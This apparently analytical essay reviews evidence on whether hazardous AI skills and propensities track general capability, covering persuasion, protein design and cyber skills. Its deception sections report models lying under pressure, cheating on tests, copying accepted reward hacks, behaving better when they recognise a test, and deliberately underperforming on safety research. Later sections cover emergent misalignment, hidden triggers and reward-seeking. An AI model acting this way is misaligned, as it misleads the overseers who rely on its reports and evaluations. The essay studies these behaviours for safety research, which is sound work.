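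In the laboratory, 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) attached to their targets. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), compares this with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model. Success depends heavily on the target, so the two rates do not show that RFdiffusion is nearly twice as good. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), reports between 1 and 18 successful designs per target.

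Tests on a computer allow a more direct comparison. In the MotifBench benchmark, models design proteins around a given structural feature. An unreleased OpenAI model succeeded with 43.7% of its designs, RFdiffusion with 27.8%, and GPT-6.2 with slightly less than that. These designs still need laboratory tests, and the models may have memorised parts of some benchmarks.

Skill at protein design seems to be improving along with general capability. oaoage reports that GPT-6.2 scored 0.57 at ranking mutations by their effect on a protein's stability, up from 0.41 for GPT-5.6. GPT-6 models are still weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence. Results from other developers' models of similar general capability would show whether OpenAI's models are unusually good at protein design or whether any model at that level could do it.

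Data from weaker models could easily have hidden this connection. When a task is far too hard for every model, all the scores are near zero and have almost no correlation with general capability. So a low correlation on a very hard task, including a hazardous one, may rise as models improve.

Specialised models depart furthest from the general factor. RFdiffusion designs proteins but can't answer an exam question or repair software, so its general capability is close to zero.

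Some models fall between the two types. OpenAI made GPT-4b micro by further training a scaled-down version of GPT-4o, mostly on protein sequences. The Decoder reported that the model's suggestions improved two proteins by up to 50 times, though outside scientists could not yet check the result. An evaluator would have to know about the extra training to realise that the model needed a separate biology test.

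### Persuasion

Persuasion is the clearest contrast to hazardous knowledge. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025). Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after talking with a model for nine minutes on average. The researchers told each model which position to argue for, and compared participants' final opinions with those of people who had no such conversation.

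Persuasiveness rose by 1.59 percentage points with each tenfold increase in training compute, and by 1.83 points among open models that the researchers had all fine-tuned in the same way. Compute is a rough stand-in for general capability, so these results suggest that persuasion depends partly on the general factor.

This relationship was much weaker among models that developers had post-trained with their own methods. Among these models, a tenfold increase was associated with a gain of only 0.32 points (interval −1.18 to 1.85). The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), although both were probably much larger.

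It also beat an older version of GPT-4o, from August 2024, by 3.5 points in a direct comparison. The two versions were probably the same size and differed in their post-training. At 1.59 points for every tenfold increase in compute, a developer would need about 160 times as much to get the same gain from size alone.

The newer GPT-4o may also have improved in general capability, so this comparison can't show how much of the gain is specific to persuasion. In another experiment that separates the two kinds of improvement more cleanly, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, a chat model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most.

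The selector made two open models 2.3 points more persuasive on average without changing the models themselves, so their scores on general benchmarks, taken without the selector, would stay the same. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to 9, which put it at least level with the older GPT-4o.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems. That is plausible, but in this case a version of GPT-4o chose the small model's replies. This method added only 0.6 points for commercial models, perhaps because their replies varied less, which gave the selector less to choose from.

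The prompt also affected how persuasive models were. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence had an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. An evaluator who used only the second prompt would underestimate what the models could do. Adapting arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point.

The most persuasive models made many factual claims, but their claims were often less accurate. The share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower for the newer GPT-4o than for the older one. Among the open models with identical fine-tuning, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, which is consistent with one general factor. However, a single factor can't describe post-training that makes a model more persuasive and less accurate.

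These experiments used short conversations with paid participants, and the newest models tested came out in early 2025. People may be less willing to discuss politics with a chatbot in their own time. In the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

A developer can use a model's general score to make a reasonable first estimate of its hazardous biological and chemical knowledge, provided the model has not had specialised training. The score does little to predict how a new model will rank among leading models in persuasion, so developers should test persuasion again after each major change in post-training, even if general capability has barely moved. There is not yet enough evidence for forecasts to replace trials of how much a model helps with practical laboratory work.

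## Does deception rise with general capability?

The ability to deceive very probably rises with general capability, but how often models lie or cheat does not reliably follow it. Ability and frequency need separate measurements, because a weak model may lie badly but more often than a highly capable one. Many of the newest figures are for cheating, or taking a forbidden shortcut to complete a task. Cheating often misleads whoever relies on the result, but a model may also break a rule by misunderstanding it.

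### The abilities behind deception

To deceive someone deliberately, a model has to work out what that person believes, plan what to say or do, and recognise the situation it is in. Teaching and negotiating require the same abilities, so a developer can hardly avoid improving these abilities while making a model more useful.

Psychologists use short stories to test whether children can track other people's beliefs, and researchers give similar stories to language models. In a typical story, Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves, Ben moves them to a shelf, and the model has to say where Anna will look. A correct answer by itself is weak evidence that the model tracks beliefs, because such stories are common in training text and the model may have learned the pattern.

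Long tasks test planning. The length of the tasks that models can complete has risen with the ECI, so planning seems to follow general capability fairly closely.

In automated audits, Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity to test whether the model recognises its situation. A judge model rates each transcript from 1 to 10, and a rating of 6 or more means the audited model treated the situation as a test and this influenced something it did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the share of transcripts rated 6 or more was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. OpenAI has also said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026).

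We would expect this if the ability rose with general capability, but all four figures come from one developer, whose training methods may also have changed. The rating also mixes ability with propensity, so a model that recognised every test but behaved as usual would get a low rating.

Some of the relevant reasoning has appeared in models behind the frontier. In standard tests, GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions might affect later training. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, describe this as both a capability and a propensity. A model with bad goals would need such reasoning to preserve them by behaving well during training. GLM-5.3, however, seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. These transcript examples can't show whether stronger models reason this way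 more often.

The broadest comparison is by Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They tested 13 models from 2025 and 2026 on 29 tasks and gave each model three scores, which they multiplied:

risk score = motive × capability × evasion

Motive is how far the model pursues goals its users did not intend. Capability covers autonomous work, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Evasion covers situational awareness, deception, persuasion, hiding abilities and sabotage. Suppose two models both score 0.6 on capability. If the first scores 0.2 on motive and 0.3 on evasion, and the second scores 0.4 on motive and 0.6 on evasion, the second model's risk score is four times as high.

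GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often in simulations where a model could pursue a harmful goal without a monitor noticing. Across the 13 models, the risk score correlated at 0.84 with the average failure rate. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95.

These scores are weaker evidence of how the ability to deceive relates to the general factor. Capability here means a few hazardous skills rather than a general index, and the deception score depends on what models did, so a model that could deceive well but didn't would probably score low. The best evidence that the ability rises is therefore indirect: the skills it depends on are improving.

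### Lying under pressure

Many tests of honesty have measured knowledge instead, one of the problems that *Safetywashing* describes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by comparing a model's statements with its beliefs as well as with the truth.

Each of MASK's 1,500 examples concerns a fact that anyone can check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The model first answers a prompt that gives it a reason to state something false. It also answers three neutral questions about the same fact, plus two indirect questions if the fact is yes-or-no. If the neutral answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. A second model extracts a definite answer from each response, and a program compares the answers.

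A model lies if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief, and it is inaccurate if its belief is false. For example, a model that writes that the poverty rate was 4% is lying if it believes the rate was 11%, but honest and wrong if it believes the rate was 4%. Refusing or giving an evasive answer doesn't count as a lie. Human labels for 150 examples matched the automatic result 86.4% of the time.

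Among 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty, so models trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but also to lie more.

This is the best evidence that dishonesty rises with general capability, but the scoring probably exaggerates the rise. The honesty score is 100% minus the share of all examples on which the model lies, and a model with no consistent belief about a fact cannot lie about it. Suppose two models each lie in half of the cases where they hold a belief, but one holds beliefs on 60% of the facts and the other on 90%. Their lie rates are then 30% and 45%, so the second model gets a lower honesty score only because it knows more.

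There were also large differences that scale doesn't explain well. Grok 2 lied on 63.0% of the examples and Llama 3.1 405B on 28.0%. GPT-4.5 was probably much larger than GPT-4o but lied about as often (43.5% compared with 44.5%). Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied less than its predecessor, 3.5 Sonnet (26.6% compared with 33.4%). These comparisons fit the researchers' view that design decisions and fine-tuning matter more than scale alone. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so MASK's correlation may not hold for current ones.

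### Five cheating rates

Newer figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates below are from the tracker's front page and Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The general scores that Mantell and Stewart reported in October are for models closely related to three of those listed, so they are only a rough guide.

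| Model | Runs with cheating | Closest relative's general score in October |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | GPT-6 Astra, tied for first |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | Claude Fable 5.1, 166 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Gemini 4 Argon, 166 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | – |

Five models are too few to establish that more capable models cheat less, unless the pattern is almost perfect. Even if the correlation between capability and cheating among five models were −0.8, the 95% interval would run from about −0.99 to 0.28, so a weak positive relationship would still be possible. If the capability and cheating rankings were exact opposites except for one neighbouring pair, chance alone would produce a match or reversal at least that close about 8% of the time.

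These five models also include the one with the lowest rate and the two with the highest among the 20 on the benchmark, which makes the relationship look stronger than it would in a random sample. Two of the five are from Google, and models from the same developer often share training methods. OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest rates, so the ranking may reflect how those companies train their models rather than how capable the models are.

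Comparing models from the same developer removes part of this problem. OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1% of runs, almost the same as Astra's 0.8%. The rate fell sharply from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. Small differences mean little, though. Faisal reports an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, and if each scenario had five runs, Astra cheated in only one run out of 125.

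The table shows that greater capability does not always lead to more cheating, since the model with the lowest rate is a successor to one of October's two top-scoring models.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found no clear trend. AISI checked for forbidden actions in its cybersecurity tests, and every model it examined attempted some. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, from 475 runs each. The differences among the three OpenAI rates could be due to chance. AISI counts only the attempts its monitor detected, so the true rates could be higher. It doesn't assume that the models meant to deceive anyone.

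The ranking of models can also change with the test. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tied in Gray Swan's results. But *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that on a benchmark of tempting shortcuts, Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time and Fable 5.2 about 10%. However, peralice judged that Opus 5.5 lied and overstated its results about as often as Fable 5.2.

A single rate may therefore combine several tendencies. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, found this for a simpler behaviour, refusing harmful requests. They analysed 81 AI models' responses to 398 prompts, and a statistical model with three separate tendencies predicted new responses clearly better than any with one. If even refusal isn't a single trait, lying under pressure and cheating at programming probably don't reflect a single trait either, so a low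 rate of cheating is weak evidence of honesty elsewhere.

### After a teammate's cheat gets through

The strongest evidence that setting matters comes from experiments that change the setting and keep the model the same. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 such experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions told it not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible, so an agent could pass only by cheating.

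Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. In other experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' work. When the record showed a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

The record could have this effect by showing agents how to cheat, or by suggesting that cheating was allowed. Vaid's results mostly support the second explanation. Showing lone agents an unattributed working cheat raised the number that cheated from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. A sentence that said code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests had a larger effect, although it contained no code. Of the 68 lone agents that read it, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence.

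Rejecting a cheat gave only limited protection against other agents cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that later saw those cheats also cheated. In networks of 256 agents where nobody labelled the work, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced the overall cheating rate after three rounds from 30% to 12%.

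The effect varied greatly between models, and it did not simply grow with capability:

| Model | No accepted cheats in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |

GPT-4.1 is much older than Terra and Claude Opus 5.5, but showing it one accepted cheat raised its cheating rate by 77 percentage points, compared with 41 for Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When shown an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so it had evidently identified the problem.

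That does not make Claude models immune in general. Vaid notes that another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid's tasks were also narrow. Every one was a programming problem with one faulty test, and most of the experiments started with a planted cheat. The habit did not always last, since all 3,055 agents in the large networks followed the rule on a second problem.

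Instructions can also considerably change how often models cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, but increased it in four models. A forecast of a model's cheating rate in one setting may therefore be badly wrong in another.

### When a model recognises the test

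Deception is the hardest residual to measure because a model may change its behaviour when it recognises a test. A model that deceives nobody in a test may have done this, but it may also lack the ability to deceive, or have the ability but little tendency to use it. Success in a simulated cyberattack is easier to interpret because it shows that the model can complete one.

Peralice's experiment suggests that recognising a test can make a model cheat much less. In a task that offered a tempting shortcut, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. Adding a sentence that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced this to 7%. The same sentence reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers one task, but a fall as large as Fable 5.2's would change a model's place in most rankings.

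This kind of error is especially troublesome because it probably grows with general capability. Suppose two models both cheat on 20% of ordinary tasks, but neither cheats when it recognises a test. If the weaker model recognises 10% of tests and the stronger one 80%, their measured rates are 18% and 4%. The stronger model appears far more honest, although both behave the same in ordinary use. Across a series of such models, measured cheating would fall as capability rose, even if the actual rate in ordinary use stayed at 20%.

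We don't know how much of this has happened in Gray Swan's results or anyone else's. Cheema objects that Anthropic reports how often awareness of a test influenced Mythos 5.2, but says little about how much it changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If the model behaved perfectly in the 43% of transcripts where awareness influenced it, and the other 57% were typical of ordinary use, a measured misconduct rate of 4% would correspond to a true rate of 7%. The error would be larger if the model recognised tests mainly in the situations where it was otherwise most likely to misbehave, and zero if awareness had no effect on its behaviour.

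Asking a model about its cheating afterwards isn't a reliable check. In AISI's tests, models described their attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often did not mention the cheating in their written reasoning. In some cases, the model may have honestly misunderstood the rules.

A model's conduct can also distort its scores for other skills. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperformed on safety research, which would make it look less able than it is. Cheating makes models look more able than they are. In Kouremetis's tests under the ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, that difference corresponds to about 7 points on the capability scale.

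### A by-product of capability, or of training and setting?

Deception may be an ordinary by-product of general capability, because a model that understands people and plans well can use those skills to mislead, whether or not anyone trained it to. MASK supports this view with its finding that compute and honesty are negatively correlated. Huang and colleagues also found supporting evidence when they tested three Qwen models with extended reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning improved the models' capabilities but also strengthened their unintended motives. If this holds generally, developers will find it hard to get the benefits of reasoning without some of the risk.

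The argument that training and setting matter rests on how much behavior varies when capability is similar or identical. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores but different failure rates. In Vaid's experiments, a model that rarely cheated alone cheated almost every time after seeing a cheat that had been accepted, with no change to its weights. AISI attributes the differences it found largely to training techniques, some of which may teach models to please a grader.

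The first argument is convincing about models' ability to deceive, and the second about their propensity to do so. MASK is the main evidence against separating the two, but its scoring penalises models that have more beliefs to contradict, and the models it tested are old. A more serious objection is that the newest models may recognise when they are being tested, which could hide a real rise in deception. This explains Vaid's results less easily, because both groups of agents took the same kind of test.

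General capability is a reasonable guide for forecasting how well a model could deceive, but evaluators have to measure how often it does so separately for each model and setting. AISI warns that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more damage, so the harm could grow even if models cheated no more often.

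## Why do training data and fine-tuning raise some skills more than others?

Models get more data and more practice in some fields than in others, and each gain seems to spread mainly to skills that use the same underlying abilities. Researchers disagree about how far gains spread. This matters for safety because it determines whether a developer can raise a hazardous skill without meaning to, and whether the general score would show the increase.

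### One cause, separate causes or overlapping ones

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI proposed two explanations of the general factor. The "deep" explanation is that one ability underlies every skill, and the "contingent" explanation is that there are many abilities, which developers pay for separately. The contingent explanation seemed to fit when AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. The deep explanation seemed to fit when large language models learned to predict the next word of ordinary web text and soon beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

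Psychologists have had a similar argument about people for more than a century. Spearman thought that test scores correlate because of a single common cause. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson offered a different explanation, which Krakauer applies to AI. If the mind contains many small, independent abilities and every test uses a sample of them, two tests will correlate because their samples overlap, even without a general ability that affects both.

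Under Thomson's explanation, tests can correlate exactly as they would if there were a general factor. Suppose there are 1,000 equally important abilities, of which a vocabulary test uses 640 and a drawing test uses 250. If each test's abilities are a random sample, the tests share about 160, and their correlation is 160/√(640 × 250) = 0.4. A model with one general factor and loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 gives the same correlation, because 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Each loading is the square root of the fraction of abilities the test uses (0.64 and 0.25), and this rule works for any number of tests. An analyst would find a clean general factor that reflects only how many abilities each test uses.

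Overlapping abilities are a middle case between Burnham's two worlds, and all three explanations make different predictions about spikes:

| Explanation | What happens when a developer trains one skill | Where spikes should appear |
|---|---|---|
| One ability (deep) | Every skill improves | Almost nowhere |
| Overlapping abilities | Skills that share abilities with it improve | In groups of related skills |
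| Separate abilities (contingent) | Only that skill improves | Wherever developers invest most |

Burnham suggests testing the deep explanation with a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no model has seen in training. If one ability governs everything, scores on that benchmark should correlate strongly with general capability. But outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make low correlations look more common than they are.

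The closest existing result is the very low correlation between scores on visual pattern puzzles and standard benchmarks. It is only weak evidence against the deep explanation because it comes from so few models. A better approach is to change one part of a model's training and measure how its other skills change.

### The mix of pretraining data

A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, its initial training on general text. We expect more chemistry text to give a model more knowledge of chemistry, and the effect of data is clear in extreme cases such as the protein model GPT-4b micro.

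For ordinary models the effect is hard to measure, because developers rarely publish their data mixes. Hardy and colleagues estimate it indirectly from a public leaderboard. Model size accounted for roughly 40% of the variation in scores, and the contributor who submitted the model accounted for about 9%, more than the model's architecture did. Contributors differ in many ways besides their data, including their training methods and how well they document their models, so the 9% does not estimate the effect of data alone.

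The cleanest experiment would train copies of one model on different data and keep everything else the same. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* uses this design to study behavior. One copy is trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the aligned action in a difficult situation, another is trained on documents about AIs that choose the misaligned one, and a third skips this stage. All three then get the same reasoning training. To study skills, a developer could replace those documents with texts on computer security and test each copy on a wide range of benchmarks.

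Pretraining probably also limits what later training can bring out. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that many versions of a model that specialise in different tasks lie close to its pretrained weights. Its training method is to try small random changes to the weights and keep those that raise the score. If random guessing is enough to find a specialist, a developer may need little extra training to produce a spike. The diversity of these specialists also fits poorly with the deep explanation, under which a small change should make a model better or worse at everything.

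### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. This is easiest when a program can check the result, as with a mathematical answer or a piece of code. It is much harder to check automatically whether an essay is good. According to the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, when OpenAI used reinforcement learning to turn GPT-4o into o1, the gains were largest in fields where results can be checked. Many hacking tasks are also in this group, because a program can test whether an attack worked.

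A model's starting skill also affects how fast it learns. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and training makes the better-than-average ones more likely. If all the answers are equally good or equally bad, the model learns nothing from that problem. Reflection expresses this with a simple formula:

rate of increase in reward = κη · σ

Here κη is a constant for the training recipe, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards within a group. When each answer either passes or fails, σ = √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. σ is 0.5 when the model succeeds half the time and about 0.1 when it succeeds 1% of the time, so the more reliable skill improves about five times as fast. If the model never succeeds, σ is 0 and the skill doesn't improve.

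Reflection fitted the constant on one training run, and the formula's predictions then correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains in 318 runs. But the formula only describes gains on the rewarded tasks, not how far those gains spread to other tasks.

*LegoEnv* (2026) trained the model Qwen3.8-27B on 1,516 simulated tasks with automatic checks and found that the gains carried over little to testing. The test pass rate rose from 37.6% to between 38.3% and 41.3% within 40 training steps, which was not a statistically significant gain, and then stopped improving. The reward on the training tasks kept rising, so the model was still learning, but only about those tasks.

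Training can also make neighbouring skills worse. In the same project, two weaker models trained to imitate recorded solutions then scored five to eight points lower on a test of whether a model refrains from calling a tool when none suits the request. Every training task had required an action, so the models never practised declining. Another model, Qwen3.5-27B, dropped from 63.3 to 54.1 on a test of using tools over a long conversation. Hardy and colleagues report that some post-training practices raise some benchmark scores while lowering others. Neither of Burnham's explanations predicts these losses, since training should raise every skill in the deep world and leave untrained skills unchanged in the contingent one.

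*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) looks more favourable to the deep explanation. It examines how reinforcement learning with 7 training algorithms changes the tables of weights inside 8 models. The simplest part of the change, a single pattern repeated at different strengths across the rows of a table, was enough to recover more than 99% of the improvement in reasoning. However, this simple change could equally be specific to the kind of problem in the training set rather than a change in one general ability. Telling which would require measuring unrelated skills.

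### Skills that share components

Some skills improve without explicit training. OpenAI's o3 could work out where a photograph was taken, although SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to do so. The model did this by combining its existing abilities to zoom in on an image, reason about what it saw and run calculations.

Exploiting software may be a more serious example. Anthropic says it did not train Claude Mythos Preview directly for this skill. The skill could plausibly have come from better programming, because exploiting a flaw requires reading unfamiliar code, working out what it does and writing a program that behaves exactly as intended. An AI developer that improves these abilities for ordinary customers therefore also makes the model more useful to attackers.

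Exploiting software and programming share component skills, which easily explains why Mythos Preview improved at exploits, but it is harder to explain why it seems to have improved more at exploits than at programming. One possibility is that an exploit requires many abilities at once, so modest gains in each produce a large gain in complete attacks. Another is that Anthropic's programming tasks included a lot of debugging and security work, even if hacking was never the aim. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing the training tasks.

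Evaluators cannot always guess which skills share components. Maimon and colleagues found that two question-answering tests belonged to different factors, one shared with graduate-level reasoning and the other with understanding long documents. Symbolic arithmetic shared a factor with judging whether summaries were faithful, apparently because both require precision. Evaluators who compared only tests on the same subject would have missed that link.

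### Fine-tuning on a narrow field

Fine-tuning a general model on one field is the most direct way to raise its skill in that field above the level expected from its general ability. Some commercial models, such as OpenAI's Codex series, already specialise in programming, and a company could develop one for cybersecurity in the same way.

A cyber-specialised model may score higher than a general one because it has learned something new or because it has stopped refusing to do security work. Suppose a general model solves 40% of the tasks and refuses another 30%, while its specialised version solves 65% and refuses none. If the general model could have solved most of the tasks it refused, the specialised one has learned very little. An evaluator can find out by testing a version of the general model that doesn't refuse.

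Narrow fine-tuning may be easy to detect by examining a model's internals. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that it strongly biases a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. They could identify the field of the fine-tuning from these biases with simple tools. An auditor with access to the weights might therefore discover a specialism that the developer had not mentioned, but knowing the field wouldn't show how much skill the model had gained.

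### Can a developer hold one skill back?

If skills were completely separate, a developer could remove one without affecting related skills. Anthropic says it tried something close to this while training Claude Opus 4.7, experimenting with reducing the model's cyber capabilities more than its other capabilities. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the blogger thezvi, reports the cybersecurity results from Anthropic's system card. The Decoder gives the scores on OfficeQA Pro, a test of reasoning about documents.

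| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 74% | 73% | 83% |
| Firefox exploits, full success | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% |
| Firefox exploits, partial success | 22.8% | 45.2% | – |
| OfficeQA Pro | 57.1% | 80.6% | – |

At first, the attempt seemed to work. Opus 4.7 improved greatly at working with documents, and The Decoder calls its progress in coding a big leap, but its scores on Cybench and CyberGym barely changed. Cybench scores are too close to the ceiling to be very informative. CyberGym is more useful because Mythos Preview's score shows that there was still room to improve.

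Opus 4.7 scored 6 percentage points lower on CyberGym than we would expect from its estimated general capability. If Opus 4.6 was on Anthropic's trend line, Opus 4.7 gained about 3 points of general capability in the two months between them. With a slope of 0.1, that should have raised the CyberGym score from 74% to about 79%. The shortfall is far larger than the error of about 1 percentage point we would expect from chance on some 1,500 tasks.

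The Firefox results suggest the opposite. The same calculation predicts a partial success rate of about 28%, but Opus 4.7 reached 45.2%. If Anthropic had separated the skill from programming, we would not expect partial success to double. Full success remained rare, but it was just as rare for Opus 4.6, so we can't attribute that to the reduction.

Anthropic has not published results for a copy of Opus 4.7 trained without the reduction, so the CyberGym score could reflect either a deliberate reduction or an ordinary weakness of this model. Even a real reduction might have made the model less likely to use the skill without removing it, and further fine-tuning could undo that. The evidence is enough to conclude that coding and some cyber scores can diverge in one release, but not that a developer can make a model excellent at programming and keep it poor at hacking.

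### How narrow training changes conduct

The effects of training can spread even more widely through a model's conduct than through its skills. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code. The models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and said that humans should be enslaved, although none of this was part of the task. This effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen models.

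Later studies got mixed results when the bad behaviour was reward hacking, which means cheating to get the reward instead of doing the task. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used real programming tasks from the company's training, along with synthetic documents. Their models became broadly misaligned, sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious users. AISI repeated the experiment in 2026 with four open models, which consistently learned to cheat but became broadly misaligned much less consistently. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes an experiment in which reinforcement learning alone produced cheating without serious misalignment. Cheating may therefore cause broader misalignment only in combination with something else, perhaps documents that connect it with other bad behaviour.

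The effect can also be hidden. Qureshi summarises work by the researcher Owain Evans in which a model was trained on harmful seafood recipes mixed with normal recipes for other food. The model generally behaved well but became misaligned when a prompt mentioned the sea, even if the prompt was unrelated to cooking. An ordinary safety test would probably not mention the sea, so it would miss the problem.

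Evans's work on subliminal learning shows that training data can give a model a trait without mentioning it. A model taught to like owls wrote sequences of apparently meaningless numbers, and a preference like this can pass to another model trained on them. A developer could not prevent this by removing every document about owls.

Good behaviour can spread too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk in realistic situations. Scores rose on more than 80% of the 50-plus outside evaluations, by more than 9 points on average.

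All these results concern propensities rather than abilities. A model that starts giving malicious advice may have been able to give it all along. This could explain why so little training changes behavior so broadly, while *LegoEnv* found that skills hardly spread.

### Traits that spread without a reward

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a trait that nobody rewards, as long as it tends to appear in rewarded answers. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that this follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait:

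change in trait = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs]

The score s measures how strongly an answer shows the trait. The weight ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive if training favours answers that show the trait. The last term accounts for changes in the scores of individual answers. It is zero for traits we can read from the answer itself, since a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever model wrote it.

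Suppose 40% of a model's answers agree with the user's guess. A training step multiplies the probability of each of these answers by 1.15 and of all the others by 0.9. The share that agree rises to 0.4 × 1.15 = 46%. This increase of 0.06 equals the covariance between an answer's multiplier and whether it agrees. The formula doesn't depend on why those answers earned more reward.

Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on a small model with half a billion parameters. It answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint from the user, and received a reward only for correct answers. The hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. When they were right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. The example question had four options, so even a hint that is right half the time is twice as accurate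 as guessing. A model that could already do the arithmetic would gain less from the hints, so the effect may be weaker in large models.

Developers can use such calculations to intervene in training. Reflection's version was based on how common a habit was before reinforcement learning and how much reward it brought. Reflection used it to design filters and reward changes against unwanted habits such as unnecessary formatting.

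### Learning to please the grader

Almost any kind of reinforcement learning could make a model reward-seeking, because every task has a grader that assigns the reward. A reward-seeking model works out what the grader will reward and does that, even when its developers want something else. Such a model is hard to recognise because it behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

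Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believe. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on the reverse. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and were given a programming task they could complete only with that tool. The more the two copies differ in how often they break the promise, the more the model's honesty depends on the grader.

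The researchers applied this to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training:

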